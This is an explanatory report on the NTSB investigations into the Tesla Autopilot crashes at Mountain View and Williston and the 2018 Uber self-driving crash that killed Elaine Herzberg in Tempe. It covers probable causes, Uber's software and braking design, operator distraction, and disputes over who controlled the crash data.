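The Prius driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the lining of his aorta. The NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019) compared the two crashes using data from the Prius's event data recorder. Although the Prius was going faster, its driver experienced much lower forces. The comparison agrees with what engineers designed the attenuator to do, though two crashes in very different cars are not a controlled experiment. The board concluded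 that Huang would probably have survived if the attenuator had been working.

The delay had several causes. The California Highway Patrol attended the Prius crash but did not tell Caltrans, the state transport department, about the damage, although an agreement between them required it to. Two Caltrans workers noticed the damage on 20 March, eight days after the crash, and put out cones and a barricade. Their supervisor had no spare attenuator, storm patrols took up the next two days, and the units he found at another depot required a manager's approval because Caltrans had reserved them for other sites. His crew was off work on the day Huang crashed. Caltrans installed the replacement on 26 March.

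Caltrans allowed itself one week to repair an attenuator. It met that target if the week is counted from the day its workers found the damage, but missed it by a week if counted from the Prius crash. Most of the responsibility would have belonged to the highway patrol if this had been an isolated case, but investigators found that Caltrans had repaired this attenuator more than twice as often as any other at a left exit in its nine-county district, and had often been slow to do so. In November 2015, someone died in a crash there when the attenuator had been out of action for more than 45 days. Caltrans did not repair damage from January 2017 until April.

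The NTSB had already recommended that Caltrans improve its system for tracking repairs, after a bus hit a damaged attenuator on the same highway in San Jose in 2016. Caltrans had not replied by July 2019. In August 2019, the board addressed a new recommendation to the state agency above Caltrans, calling for guaranteed repair times. It could do this six months before it determined the cause of Huang's crash because it did not have to finish investigating the software before making recommendations about the road.

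Few other bodies could have produced one explanation that covered the carmaker, the driver, the police and the road agency. A defect investigation by NHTSA covers only the vehicle. The highway patrol normally investigates crashes like this, but it had contributed to the outcome of this one. In court, each defendant has a reason to shift responsibility to the others. The NTSB does not apportion liability, so it can add a cause without reducing anyone else's share of the responsibility. Its records of the bus crash also helped it recognise the delay as part of a pattern.

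The site's history also complicates the case against Autopilot. Drivers had hit this attenuator at least five times in the three years before Huang's crash, and at least one of those drivers, in the 2010 Prius, had no Autopilot. The layout and worn paint may have misled people as well as software. Templeton reports that the gore now has bright paint and chevrons and that he has since passed it on Autopilot many times.

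### Probable cause

All five members agreed that the probable cause was Autopilot's steering of the car into the gore "due to system limitations" and the driver's failure to respond, which they attributed to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, "likely from a cell phone game application". They found that the car's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" contributed to the crash by making it easier for Huang to become complacent and inattentive. They separately found that his injuries were worse because the attenuator was out of action, which they attributed to the highway patrol's failure to report the damage and Caltrans's "systemic problems" in making timely repairs.

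At Williston, the probable cause consisted entirely of the two drivers' failures. The board mentioned Autopilot only in the contributing factor, where it wrote that the system's design had contributed to Brown's overreliance. At Mountain View, it wrote that the monitoring of the driver had contributed to the crash itself. It also used the word "ineffective" in the statement of cause, whereas at Williston it had used the word in the findings but not in that statement.

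The facts of the two crashes explain much of the change. At Williston, Autopilot failed to respond to a danger that a truck driver had created, but at Mountain View it created the danger itself, so any plausible account of the second crash had to begin there. Still, the order was not certain in advance. Two weeks before the meeting, Templeton had predicted that the board would put most of the responsibility on Huang and none on Autopilot, because Tesla had always said that the system made mistakes and needed supervision.

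The board partly accepted Tesla's view by using the phrase "system limitations." A limitation is something a product was never able to do, and Tesla could point to roughly 50 warnings in the owner's manual. But Autosteer's main function was to keep the car in its lane, and it failed to do so on a suitable road in clear weather. An engineer might reasonably call that a malfunction. The board did not use that word, perhaps because it could not show that any component had behaved differently from its design.

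### Foreseeable misuse

Sumwalt said he was most struck by the "lack of system safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuses of technology". The argument was that if a manufacturer can predict that drivers will stop watching, warning them not to is inadequate. The staff told the members that complacency was a foreseeable problem with Level 2 systems, and that it arose because Autosteer worked well most of the time. In their view, drivers in the Tesla crashes knew the rules but did not follow them.

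Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg applied the argument to the word "beta", Tesla's label for software it was still developing. He said that a company releasing a safety-critical system with known bugs can foresee that someone will have a problem, and that replying that it had warned them is not a robust safeguard. Michael Graham, a board member and former test pilot, objected that Tesla was in effect using its customers as test drivers without training them.

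Stronger evidence of what Tesla could foresee emerged later, in the family's lawsuit. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2024) described an email that Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, wrote in March 2016 after trying Autopilot. He wrote that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". The employee Tesla designated to testify about Autopilot knew of no company research before Huang's crash into how well drivers could take over when the system failed. Before the crash, Tesla had considered monitoring drivers with a camera, but it did not introduce this until May 2021.

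Tesla responded that Huang could have avoided the crash if he had been watching the road. The company had won two earlier trials in California with similar arguments. Richard Cupp, a law professor, told Reuters that Tesla might also argue that Huang had intentionally misused the system. Tesla settled the case before a jury could decide, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

### The criticism of NHTSA

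The board called NHTSA's approach to partial automation "misguided" because it essentially relied on waiting for problems to occur. NHTSA's published guidance for automated vehicles dealt almost entirely with Level 3 and above, although the only automated cars on sale were Level 2. Manufacturers also decided which level their own cars belonged to. Chapman contrasted this with aviation, where the regulator prohibited drones weighing a few pounds from flying over people. He said cars weighing thousands of pounds were running unfinished automation under guidelines at best.

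NHTSA replied that it was reviewing the findings and had long advised developers to use appropriate strategies for the interaction between driver and vehicle. It also had numerous open investigations of Tesla crashes. But those began after the crashes had happened, and Robert Molloy, the NTSB's director of highway safety, told the meeting that "fixing problems after people die" was not a good approach.

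In a companion report on a March 2019 crash at Delray Beach, Florida, the board included NHTSA in the probable cause, which it did not do for Mountain View. At Delray Beach, a Tesla on Autopilot had gone under a trailer crossing a highway, much as at Williston. Jennifer Homendy, another member, read out the wording, which listed as a contributing factor NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers limited Level 2 systems to suitable conditions. The difference is reasonable, because such a check might have prevented Autopilot's use on the road at Delray Beach but probably not on US-101 at Mountain View.

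The omission more relevant to Huang's crash was a standard for driver monitoring. A binding standard would probably have come too late for him anyway, judging by how slowly NHTSA acted on electronic stability control. The board now asked for one, and also asked NHTSA to determine whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk to safety.

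## What happened at Tempe in 2018?

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 traveling at 39 mph hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene, five days before the Mountain View crash. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing self-driving cars. The car's automated driving system had been in control for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee in the driver's seat, was unhurt. She was responsible for watching the road and taking over if the system failed.

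Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, and tracked her until it hit her, whereas neither of the Teslas had detected the object it hit. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor failures or other faults during the trip. Investigators therefore had to explain why the car did not brake for Herzberg.

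Herzberg was crossing 380 feet south of the nearest crosswalk, where Arizona law required her to give way. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, but the median also had an X-shaped brick pattern that looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Herzberg wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. The methamphetamine level in her blood strongly suggested that she was impaired. The board could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down.

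Uber knew that people crossing away from a crosswalk were a hazard. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies representing jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered real jaywalkers during tests. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### What the software recorded

The car carried a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, as well as eight radars and a set of cameras. The software combined their readings, labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown), and predicted where it would go. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan. NTSB investigators built this timeline from data that Uber supplied:

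| Time to impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (from radar) | None | – |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | – |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | – |
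| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane | – |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object on its right |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
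| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | – | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds because the software had planned for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. The NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown that the software planned 0.2 seconds before impact took effect before Vasquez grabbed the wheel. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

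The plan made at 1.5 seconds was also a mistake. The software treated the object as stationary and planned to pass it on the right, but Herzberg was walking from left to right, so the plan would have steered the car towards where she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

### Why the software did not predict that she would cross

The software predicted an object's path from the goal it assigned to the object and the object's tracking history. The goal depended on the object's label. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. The tracking history was the series of positions where the sensors had already detected the object.

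Uber had designed the software to discard an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. Herzberg's label changed at least half a dozen times. Each time, the software treated her as a new object with a single known position, so it could not work out her direction or speed and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. Together, the discarded positions showed her steadily crossing the road, and the NTSB later drew her route from the system's data.

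Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself, because the prediction was still wrong when a label lasted, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds. The software labelled her a vehicle and then a bicycle. It assumed both would travel along their lane, so it expected her to move up the road beside the car.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses the crash to illustrate how hard it is to assign such an error to one component. The timeline shows that the predicted path was wrong, but not whether the prediction software was itself faulty or was only working from wrong labels. The paper proposes testing "what-if" questions, such as what the car would have done if its perception software had labelled Herzberg correctly.

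According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report by one of the investigation's working groups, the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It therefore would not have assumed that Herzberg meant to cross even if it had labelled her correctly. It could still have predicted her path from her observed movement, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian.

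It is less clear why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. In one passage of its final report, the board attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk. In another, the board says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. The missing goal can explain why the software predicted her path incorrectly, but it doesn't explain why the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian.

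### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could not prevent a collision without exceeding a limit on either deceleration or jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. The limits were 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) for deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³) for jerk. The jerk limit restricted how quickly the car could build up its braking.

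In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave no signal that the delay had begun.

If the car could still prevent a collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and started to slow down gradually. It would not brake hard merely to reduce the speed of an impact. At Tempe, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the limits, so it sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

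Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because the software might make extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that did not exist. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in a system under development. It objected more strongly to combining the delay with a rule against braking to soften a crash. That rule meant that the car braked most gently when a serious collision was certain. False alarms are a weaker justification for the rule than for the delay, because the software applied the rule only after spending a second checking the hazard.

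The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, gave a different account of the braking. It cited Uber as saying that emergency braking was not enabled at all while the computer was driving, and it stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrected both points. Even so, WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) described the braking system as "not designed to avoid an imminent collision", which was true only when avoiding the collision would have required more braking than Uber's limits allowed.

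### How much difference the limits made

A simplified calculation separates the effect of the one-second delay from the effect of the limits. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Suppose it had started to brake at that moment, with no delay:

| Braking | Result after 22 metres |
|---|---|
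| 7 m/s² at once | Impact at about 18 mph |
| Rising to 7 m/s² at no more than 5 m/s³ | Impact at about 35 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | The car stops after about 21 metres |

The first row uses the standard formula for constant braking, in which the square of the final speed equals the square of the initial speed minus twice the deceleration times the distance. The square of the final speed is therefore 19.3² − (2 × 7 × 22), or about 64, which gives a final speed of 8 metres per second.

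In the second row, the deceleration starts at zero and grows by 5 m/s² every second, so after *t* seconds the car has lost 2.5*t*² metres per second of speed. It covers the 22 metres in about 1.2 seconds, loses about 8 mph, and is decelerating at only about 6 m/s² when it reaches Herzberg.

The third row shows roughly the best the car could physically do. Tempe police measured the road's grip and found that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s².

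Removing the delay while keeping both limits would therefore have lowered the impact speed only slightly from the actual 39 mph. The jerk limit mattered more than the deceleration limit, because the car would have hit Herzberg before its braking reached 7 m/s². Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which in the same calculation gives an impact at about 24 mph.

Under the original limits, the car needed about 40 metres to stop from 43 mph, nearly twice the shortest distance physically possible. To stop in time, it had to recognise a collision about two seconds ahead. Two seconds before this impact, the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. The limits might have been tolerable if the predictions had been reliable, but in this system they removed most of the remaining chance to recover from a late prediction.

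The calculation leaves out some things that would have helped Herzberg. The car was already slowing gently for its turn, which would lower the 35 mph figure by a few mph. Braking would also have given her slightly longer to walk clear, which might have mattered because the damage was a little to the passenger side of the car's centre, the side she was walking towards. The calculation also ignores the moment real brakes take to respond, so the car would probably have taken longer to stop than the third row shows.

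### The braking system that Uber switched off

Volvo had equipped the XC90 with City Safety, its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking system. City Safety was designed to brake for pedestrians and cyclists, whereas the Teslas' systems were not designed to recognise a crossing trailer or a crash attenuator. It worked normally when a person was driving, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software took control. No federal standard required such a system, so Uber broke no vehicle safety standard by disabling it.

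Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands from the two systems. By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had solved both problems by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

City Safety would probably have helped Herzberg. David Zuby, the chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Claims Journal (2018) that "the fatality may not have occurred" if the system had been able to intervene. The NTSB later obtained more direct evidence from a simulation by Volvo. Because small differences in Herzberg's walk would affect when City Safety recognised the danger, Volvo modelled 20 variations of her speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds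 before the impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

In simulation, City Safety began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the difference in outcome came from how hard each system would brake. The warning would also have helped, because it would have sounded about a second and a half before Vasquez looked up.

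Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation made the favourable assumptions that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety's pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph, about the car's speed when the braking would have begun. The NTSB also says that City Safety could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian. That would leave about 15 mph, so impact speeds below 10 mph may be slightly optimistic.

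Physical tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests car safety, ran a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed course at the speed of the Tempe car while a motorised dummy pushed a bicycle across its path. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, and that car avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. The Thatcham test is better evidence for Tempe because it was run at a higher speed and included a bicycle.

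The board concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. In some respects, Uber's experimental system was worse at avoiding collisions than the production system the company had switched off.

### What the operator was doing

Vasquez had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and prohibited her from using a phone. She was alone because about five months earlier Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

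A camera inside the car recorded her face. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and she spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap of the route, along the same stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds.

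The safety operator last looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, at almost the same moment that the radar first detected Herzberg. She looked up about 5 seconds later and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to communicate with the driving system, and that her personal phone was in her purse. The records contradicted both statements. She had not touched the tablet in the last 19 minutes, and the camera showed her putting a phone in the bottom of the console before the trip. Police obtained records from video services showing that her account had streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole drive. The human-factors specialist Marc Green reports in *Death By Uber 4* that she gave another explanation, that she was using the messaging app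 Slack for work.

The video clearly shows that she was looking away from the road, and the streaming records make her phone the most likely reason. The records do not prove that she was watching the show at any particular moment, and the phone was outside the camera's view. Using Slack would also have taken her eyes off the road.

The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. When the car first detected her, it was still finishing a curve before a highway overpass, and even a careful driver might not have looked in her direction. The car reached the straight part of the road 3.9 seconds before the impact, as she entered the lane to its left. A driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection.

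These figures appear cautious. They roughly match the time to impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a car braking to a halt covers only about half as much ground in that time as one travelling at a steady speed. Calculated by distance, the 1.9 seconds becomes about 2.6 seconds.

It is harder to establish whether a driver would have noticed Herzberg. In the car's video, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found it much brighter than the video suggests. In a police test four nights after the crash, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet. The test shows there was enough light, but the officer was moving slowly and presumably expected to see someone.

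In *Death By Uber 3*, Marc Green objects that the police judged Vasquez by data from people driving conventional cars. He argues that people who passively supervise reliable automation lose vigilance and respond more slowly. On this view, the 2 to 4 seconds is a guide to what an active driver could have done, and a supervisor watching the road might have needed more of that time to respond. The board allowed for some uncertainty, finding only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

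### Probable cause

Three board members, Robert Sumwalt, Bruce Landsberg and Jennifer Homendy, adopted the report on 19 November 2019, three months before the board decided the Mountain View case. They determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was "visually distracted" by her own phone throughout the drive.

The board identified two groups of contributing factors. The first was Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system poorly when it rarely fails. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The second group was Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

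In a concurring statement, Landsberg refused to call the crash an accident because everything about it was predictable "except for the exact time and place". He said that everyone, including Herzberg, had some responsibility for their own safety, but he also called Uber's removal of the second operator a form of complacency.

Neither the probable cause nor the contributing factors mention the discarded tracking history, the missing goal or the limits on braking. The board criticised the software in its findings, but reasoned that a system under development will have limitations and will fail. The danger of those failures depends on the safeguards around the system, which here were the operator, Volvo's braking system and Uber's management of risk. That reasoning suits a test programme, where the developer knows that the software is unfinished. But someone who read only the statement of cause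 would not learn that the car had tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds, or that Uber had designed it not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid her.

Green agrees with almost all of the board's analysis but rejects its choice of probable cause, and thinks prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez. Green asks who had the best opportunity to prevent the death, judged by time and knowledge. Uber had months to design a safer test and ample evidence that people supervise automation poorly. Herzberg could have waited for a gap in the traffic, and Vasquez had a few seconds at most. Green suspects the board followed an old convention in accident investigation that treats the last event before a crash as the probable cause and earlier conditions as contributing factors.

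As Green recognises, that convention does not fully explain the statement, because Herzberg was crossing the road while Vasquez was looking down, yet the board listed the crossing only as a contributing factor. The board's reasoning about safeguards explains the statement at least as well, since Vasquez was the last safeguard left after Uber had removed the others. But that reasoning does not settle the objection. If the danger depended on the safeguards, the board had at least as much reason to name the company that chose them in the probable cause as to name the employee who failed to act as one.

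## How did investigators get the data, and who controlled it?

Each of the three reconstructions depends on data that the company under investigation had to retrieve, decode or hand over. Investigators can measure a road and inspect a wreck themselves, but only the car's own records could show when Autopilot was steering or how Uber's software had labelled Elaine Herzberg. The board's ability to check those records varied widely:

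| | Williston | Mountain View | Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car recorded | Speed, steering, warnings and the state of Autopilot; no images of the crash | Much the same; the crash damaged the computer that might have held images | Sensor output, object labels, predicted paths, planned actions, and video of the road and the operator |
| Who could decode it | Tesla | Tesla | Uber, except for the data in Volvo's own modules |
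| What investigators received | 53 variables and 42 error messages over 42 hours | Logs of the crash drive and of earlier commutes | Data for the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors detected |
| What they could check against other sources | The scene and a witness's account, but not Autopilot's behaviour | The driver's phone use, but not Autopilot's behaviour | The car's speed and movement, and the operator's account |

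### Williston: one company could read the card

According to the NTSB, the control unit in the Tesla at Williston wrote data to a removable memory card, which typically kept everything for the life of the car. The car also uploaded copies to Tesla from time to time. Data recorded since the last upload existed only in the car, and retrieving it required forcing an upload, plugging in maintenance equipment or taking out the card.

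Investigators had the card, but no commercial tool could read its data, and the car had no event data recorder (EDR). Tesla therefore retrieved and interpreted the data with its own software. It gave the board 42 hours of data, far more than the few seconds an EDR stores, but the board could not independently confirm that Tesla had decoded the values correctly or included everything relevant.

Investigators wanted to know the car's route, but Tesla could not tell them, even though the car used satellite positioning to identify the road it was on and took the time for each entry from satellite signals. Investigators worked out the route from the starting point, the few possible roads, and the car's speed and turns. The finding that Joshua Brown had used Autopilot on State Road 24, which has no divider, rests on that inference, which is probably sound because there were few other routes.

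The card also held some camera images, but they had no timestamps and matched an earlier event unrelated to the crash. Without a camera image of the trailer, the board had little chance of establishing why the camera had failed to detect it.

The NTSB also arrived late, sending a team on 13 July 2016, 67 days after Brown died. Tesla notified NHTSA of the crash and sent staff to Ocala, Florida, to help the highway patrol download the data. The order of events in the board's account suggests that the download came before the team arrived, in which case nobody from the board supervised it. Because of the delay, the NTSB began with a limited field investigation and expanded it when the team found that a full reconstruction was still possible.

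In June 2017, three months before its final report, the board released a specialist's factual report on the car's driver assistance system, as Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017) describes. Outsiders could now read the figures, but only as Tesla had decoded them. The board acknowledged in its findings that, without the manufacturer, such data "cannot be independently analyzed or verified".

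The NTSB thought the problem was growing. NHTSA had estimated that 92 percent of light vehicles from model year 2010 had an EDR that met the federal standard. That share had since been falling because carmakers were designing automated systems with their own ways of recording data. As a result, investigators could read less of the data on their own, even though cars were recording more.

### Mountain View: Tesla publishes first

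The NTSB reached the Mountain View crash much sooner. On 27 March 2018, four days after Walter Huang died, it announced that two investigators were at work. They recovered the infotainment unit and the module that controls the car's airbags and seat belts. A spokesman quoted by Teslarati, a website for Tesla enthusiasts, said the board would download the data with Tesla and the California Highway Patrol.

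On 1 April the NTSB still needed Tesla's help to decode the car's data and called the company "extremely cooperative", according to Fortune's *A Feature of Tesla Cars Makes Crashes Especially Hard to Solve* (2018). But by then Tesla had begun to publish its own account of the crash.

Tesla had signed the party agreement, which barred such releases without the board's approval. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) sets out what followed:

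- **27 March:** Tesla says it has not been able to retrieve the logs. It blames the damaged barrier for the severity of the crash and promises to share no more details until the investigation is over.
- **30 March:** Tesla announces that Autopilot was on. It says the car had repeatedly told Huang to hold the wheel earlier in the trip, once with a sound, and had sensed no hands there in the final six seconds.
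- **1 April:** The board says it is unhappy with the release.
- **2 April:** Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replies on Twitter that the NTSB is only an advisory body and that Tesla will always release critical safety data immediately.
- **10 April:** Tesla says the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. It denies moral or legal liability.
- **11 April:** Tesla announces that it has withdrawn from the party agreement.
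- **12 April:** The board announces that it has removed Tesla.

The NTSB and Tesla disagree about who ended Tesla's party status. Chairman Robert Sumwalt gave the board's version in a letter to Musk, which the NTSB (2018) placed in the public docket. Sumwalt wrote that, because of the earlier release, he had telephoned Musk on 6 April to explain the rules and warn him that the board typically removes parties that break them. Musk said Tesla would like to remain a party. On 11 April the board learned of the new statement, which Tesla had issued without notice, and Sumwalt telephoned Musk to tell him he had revoked Tesla's status.

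*Behind Tesla’s War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) contains Tesla's full reply. Tesla agreed that the board had warned it, but said it had chosen to withdraw on Tuesday 10 April and had then issued its statement. It accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety, and said it would complain to Congress and request documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

Sumwalt's version of the sequence is better supported. He wrote a day after the call and named another official who took part in it, whereas Tesla did not announce its withdrawal until late on Wednesday. Korosec wrote the same day, in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, that Tesla had withdrawn to pre-empt its removal. Both sides accepted that Tesla knew it would lose its place if it made another statement and made one anyway, which matters more than the order of events.

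### Was Tesla right to publish?

Tesla argued that an agreement preventing it from releasing information for more than a year was unacceptable. The objection had merit, since a fault that kills one driver may endanger others well before a final report appears. But the details Tesla chose to release were mostly about Huang. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted Tesla's claim that he had "about five seconds and 150 meters of unobstructed view" of the barrier and took no action. In these statements, Tesla left out the facts most useful to other owners, which were that Autosteer had turned the car towards the barrier and that the car had then accelerated.

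The board published the data in its preliminary report on 7 June, eleven weeks after the crash. The report also put the six seconds in context by showing that the car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for more than half of the last minute. Fortune (2018) noted that it drew no conclusions about the cause. So even if Tesla had not released the data immediately, the public need not have waited a year for it.

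Tesla also complained that the board itself had released "partial bits of incomplete information". The complaint had some basis, because on 1 April the NTSB had confirmed that it knew of reports that Huang had previously been concerned about Autopilot, which was unfavorable to Tesla. But the board was acknowledging reports that already existed, while Tesla was publishing information from logs that nobody else could read.

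The board said it removed Tesla because incomplete releases lead to "speculation and incorrect assumptions" about the cause, according to Torque News. Ted Lopatkiewicz, a former NTSB spokesman, told Bloomberg that if parties could publish their own explanations, the public would get a series of conflicting, self-serving statements. In the Mountain View case, Tesla was the only party that could issue an explanation based on the logs, so Huang's family could not answer it with data of their own.

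Tesla's reply of 12 April also claimed that its drivers were 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident, based on one death per 320 million miles in cars with Autopilot hardware and one per 86 million miles for all American vehicles. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison sets fairly new, expensive cars against vehicles of every age and type, and includes miles driven with Autopilot off. It is therefore weak evidence about Autopilot and does not explain why Huang's car left its lane.

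### Did the data keep coming?

When Tesla lost party status, it lost the right to review the draft factual reports. Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash* pointed out that Tesla might also no longer see some of the investigators' information before the public did. After 12 April, Tesla no longer had a party's duty to give the board what it learned in the Mountain View investigation, so the board had to rely on Tesla's goodwill or a subpoena.

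ISHN's *Tesla kicked out of NTSB investigation* (2018) reports that the NTSB said it expected Tesla to cooperate with future requests for data. Tesla also remained a party to two other investigations, into a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, and an August 2017 battery fire near Lake Forest, California.

The evidence that Tesla kept cooperating is indirect. The NTSB based its account of the crash on performance data downloaded from the car, but Tesla had read the logs by 30 March and could have supplied much of this data before its removal from the investigation. The later record is more suggestive, because the board's staff described 15 days of earlier driving, a joint attempt with Tesla's engineers to recover images, and two software updates that Tesla made after the crash. The staff would have had difficulty assembling all of that if Tesla had stopped answering questions in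 April 2018.

Palo Alto Online's *New documents show man killed in fiery Tesla crash reported problems* (2020) reported that the board released nearly 1,500 pages of material in February 2020. Readers commenting on the article discussed a spreadsheet of the car's data, and one asked why it showed a speed of 179 mph about half an hour before the crash. Nobody in the thread explained it. An anonymous comment is poor evidence of what a file contains, and logs often include bad values. But someone without Tesla's software could not have determined whether such a value came from a faulty sensor, a conversion error or something else.

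### Tempe: a second company's records

The NTSB learned of the Tempe crash the next day. The parties to its investigation were Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. The Tempe police were not a party, although they ran a visibility test and obtained some of the most important evidence.

Uber gave investigators what the NTSB called a "comprehensive dataset", covering the preparations in Uber's garage and about 39 minutes on public roads. Investigators also asked Uber to play back the sensor readings and the car's movements, which they used to build the timeline of the last seconds before the crash. Uber's data showed how the software classified Herzberg at each moment and where it expected her to go, whereas Tesla's log at Williston had shown only that the car did not detect the truck.

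Investigators got so much data partly because Uber was open with them, but also because the car was a test vehicle. Uber's engineers needed detailed recordings to improve the software, and they regularly reviewed video from the car's eleven driving cameras. A carmaker selling finished cars has less need to store such detail for every trip, so it might have had much less to hand over even if it had been equally helpful.

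Investigators could also check part of Uber's account against data from Volvo, which had built the car. Volvo's standard control modules had separately recorded 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, and the NTSB found that this data agreed with Uber's about how the car had moved. The Volvo module that logs driver assistance activity had recorded none during the trip, which is consistent with Uber's statement that it had switched those systems off. In the Williston and Mountain View crashes, Tesla had made both the car and the driving software, so investigators had no second manufacturer to ask.

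Investigators could not use Volvo's modules to confirm how Uber's software had labelled Herzberg, why it had discarded her earlier positions or how the one-second delay before braking worked. For these, the board relied on Uber's data and explanations. The preliminary report had already shown the risk of this reliance, since it gave a mistaken account of the emergency braking and cited Uber as the source. Uber may have explained its system badly or investigators may have misunderstood it, but either way the board had published a description of the design before it could test it.

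The same caution applies to a simulation that Uber ran for the investigation using its September 2018 software. In the simulation, the car recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. Uber chose the software and built the simulation. Its engineers had also had six months to study the crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the car would have handled a different pedestrian.

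The evidence about Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was easier to check because it came from several sources, so investigators did not have to trust either her or Uber. Uber supplied the video of her face, along with a data log and a video record of the tablet she said she had been using. The police obtained her streaming history from the video services, which had no stake in whether she or the software was to blame.

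### When Tesla could not find the data

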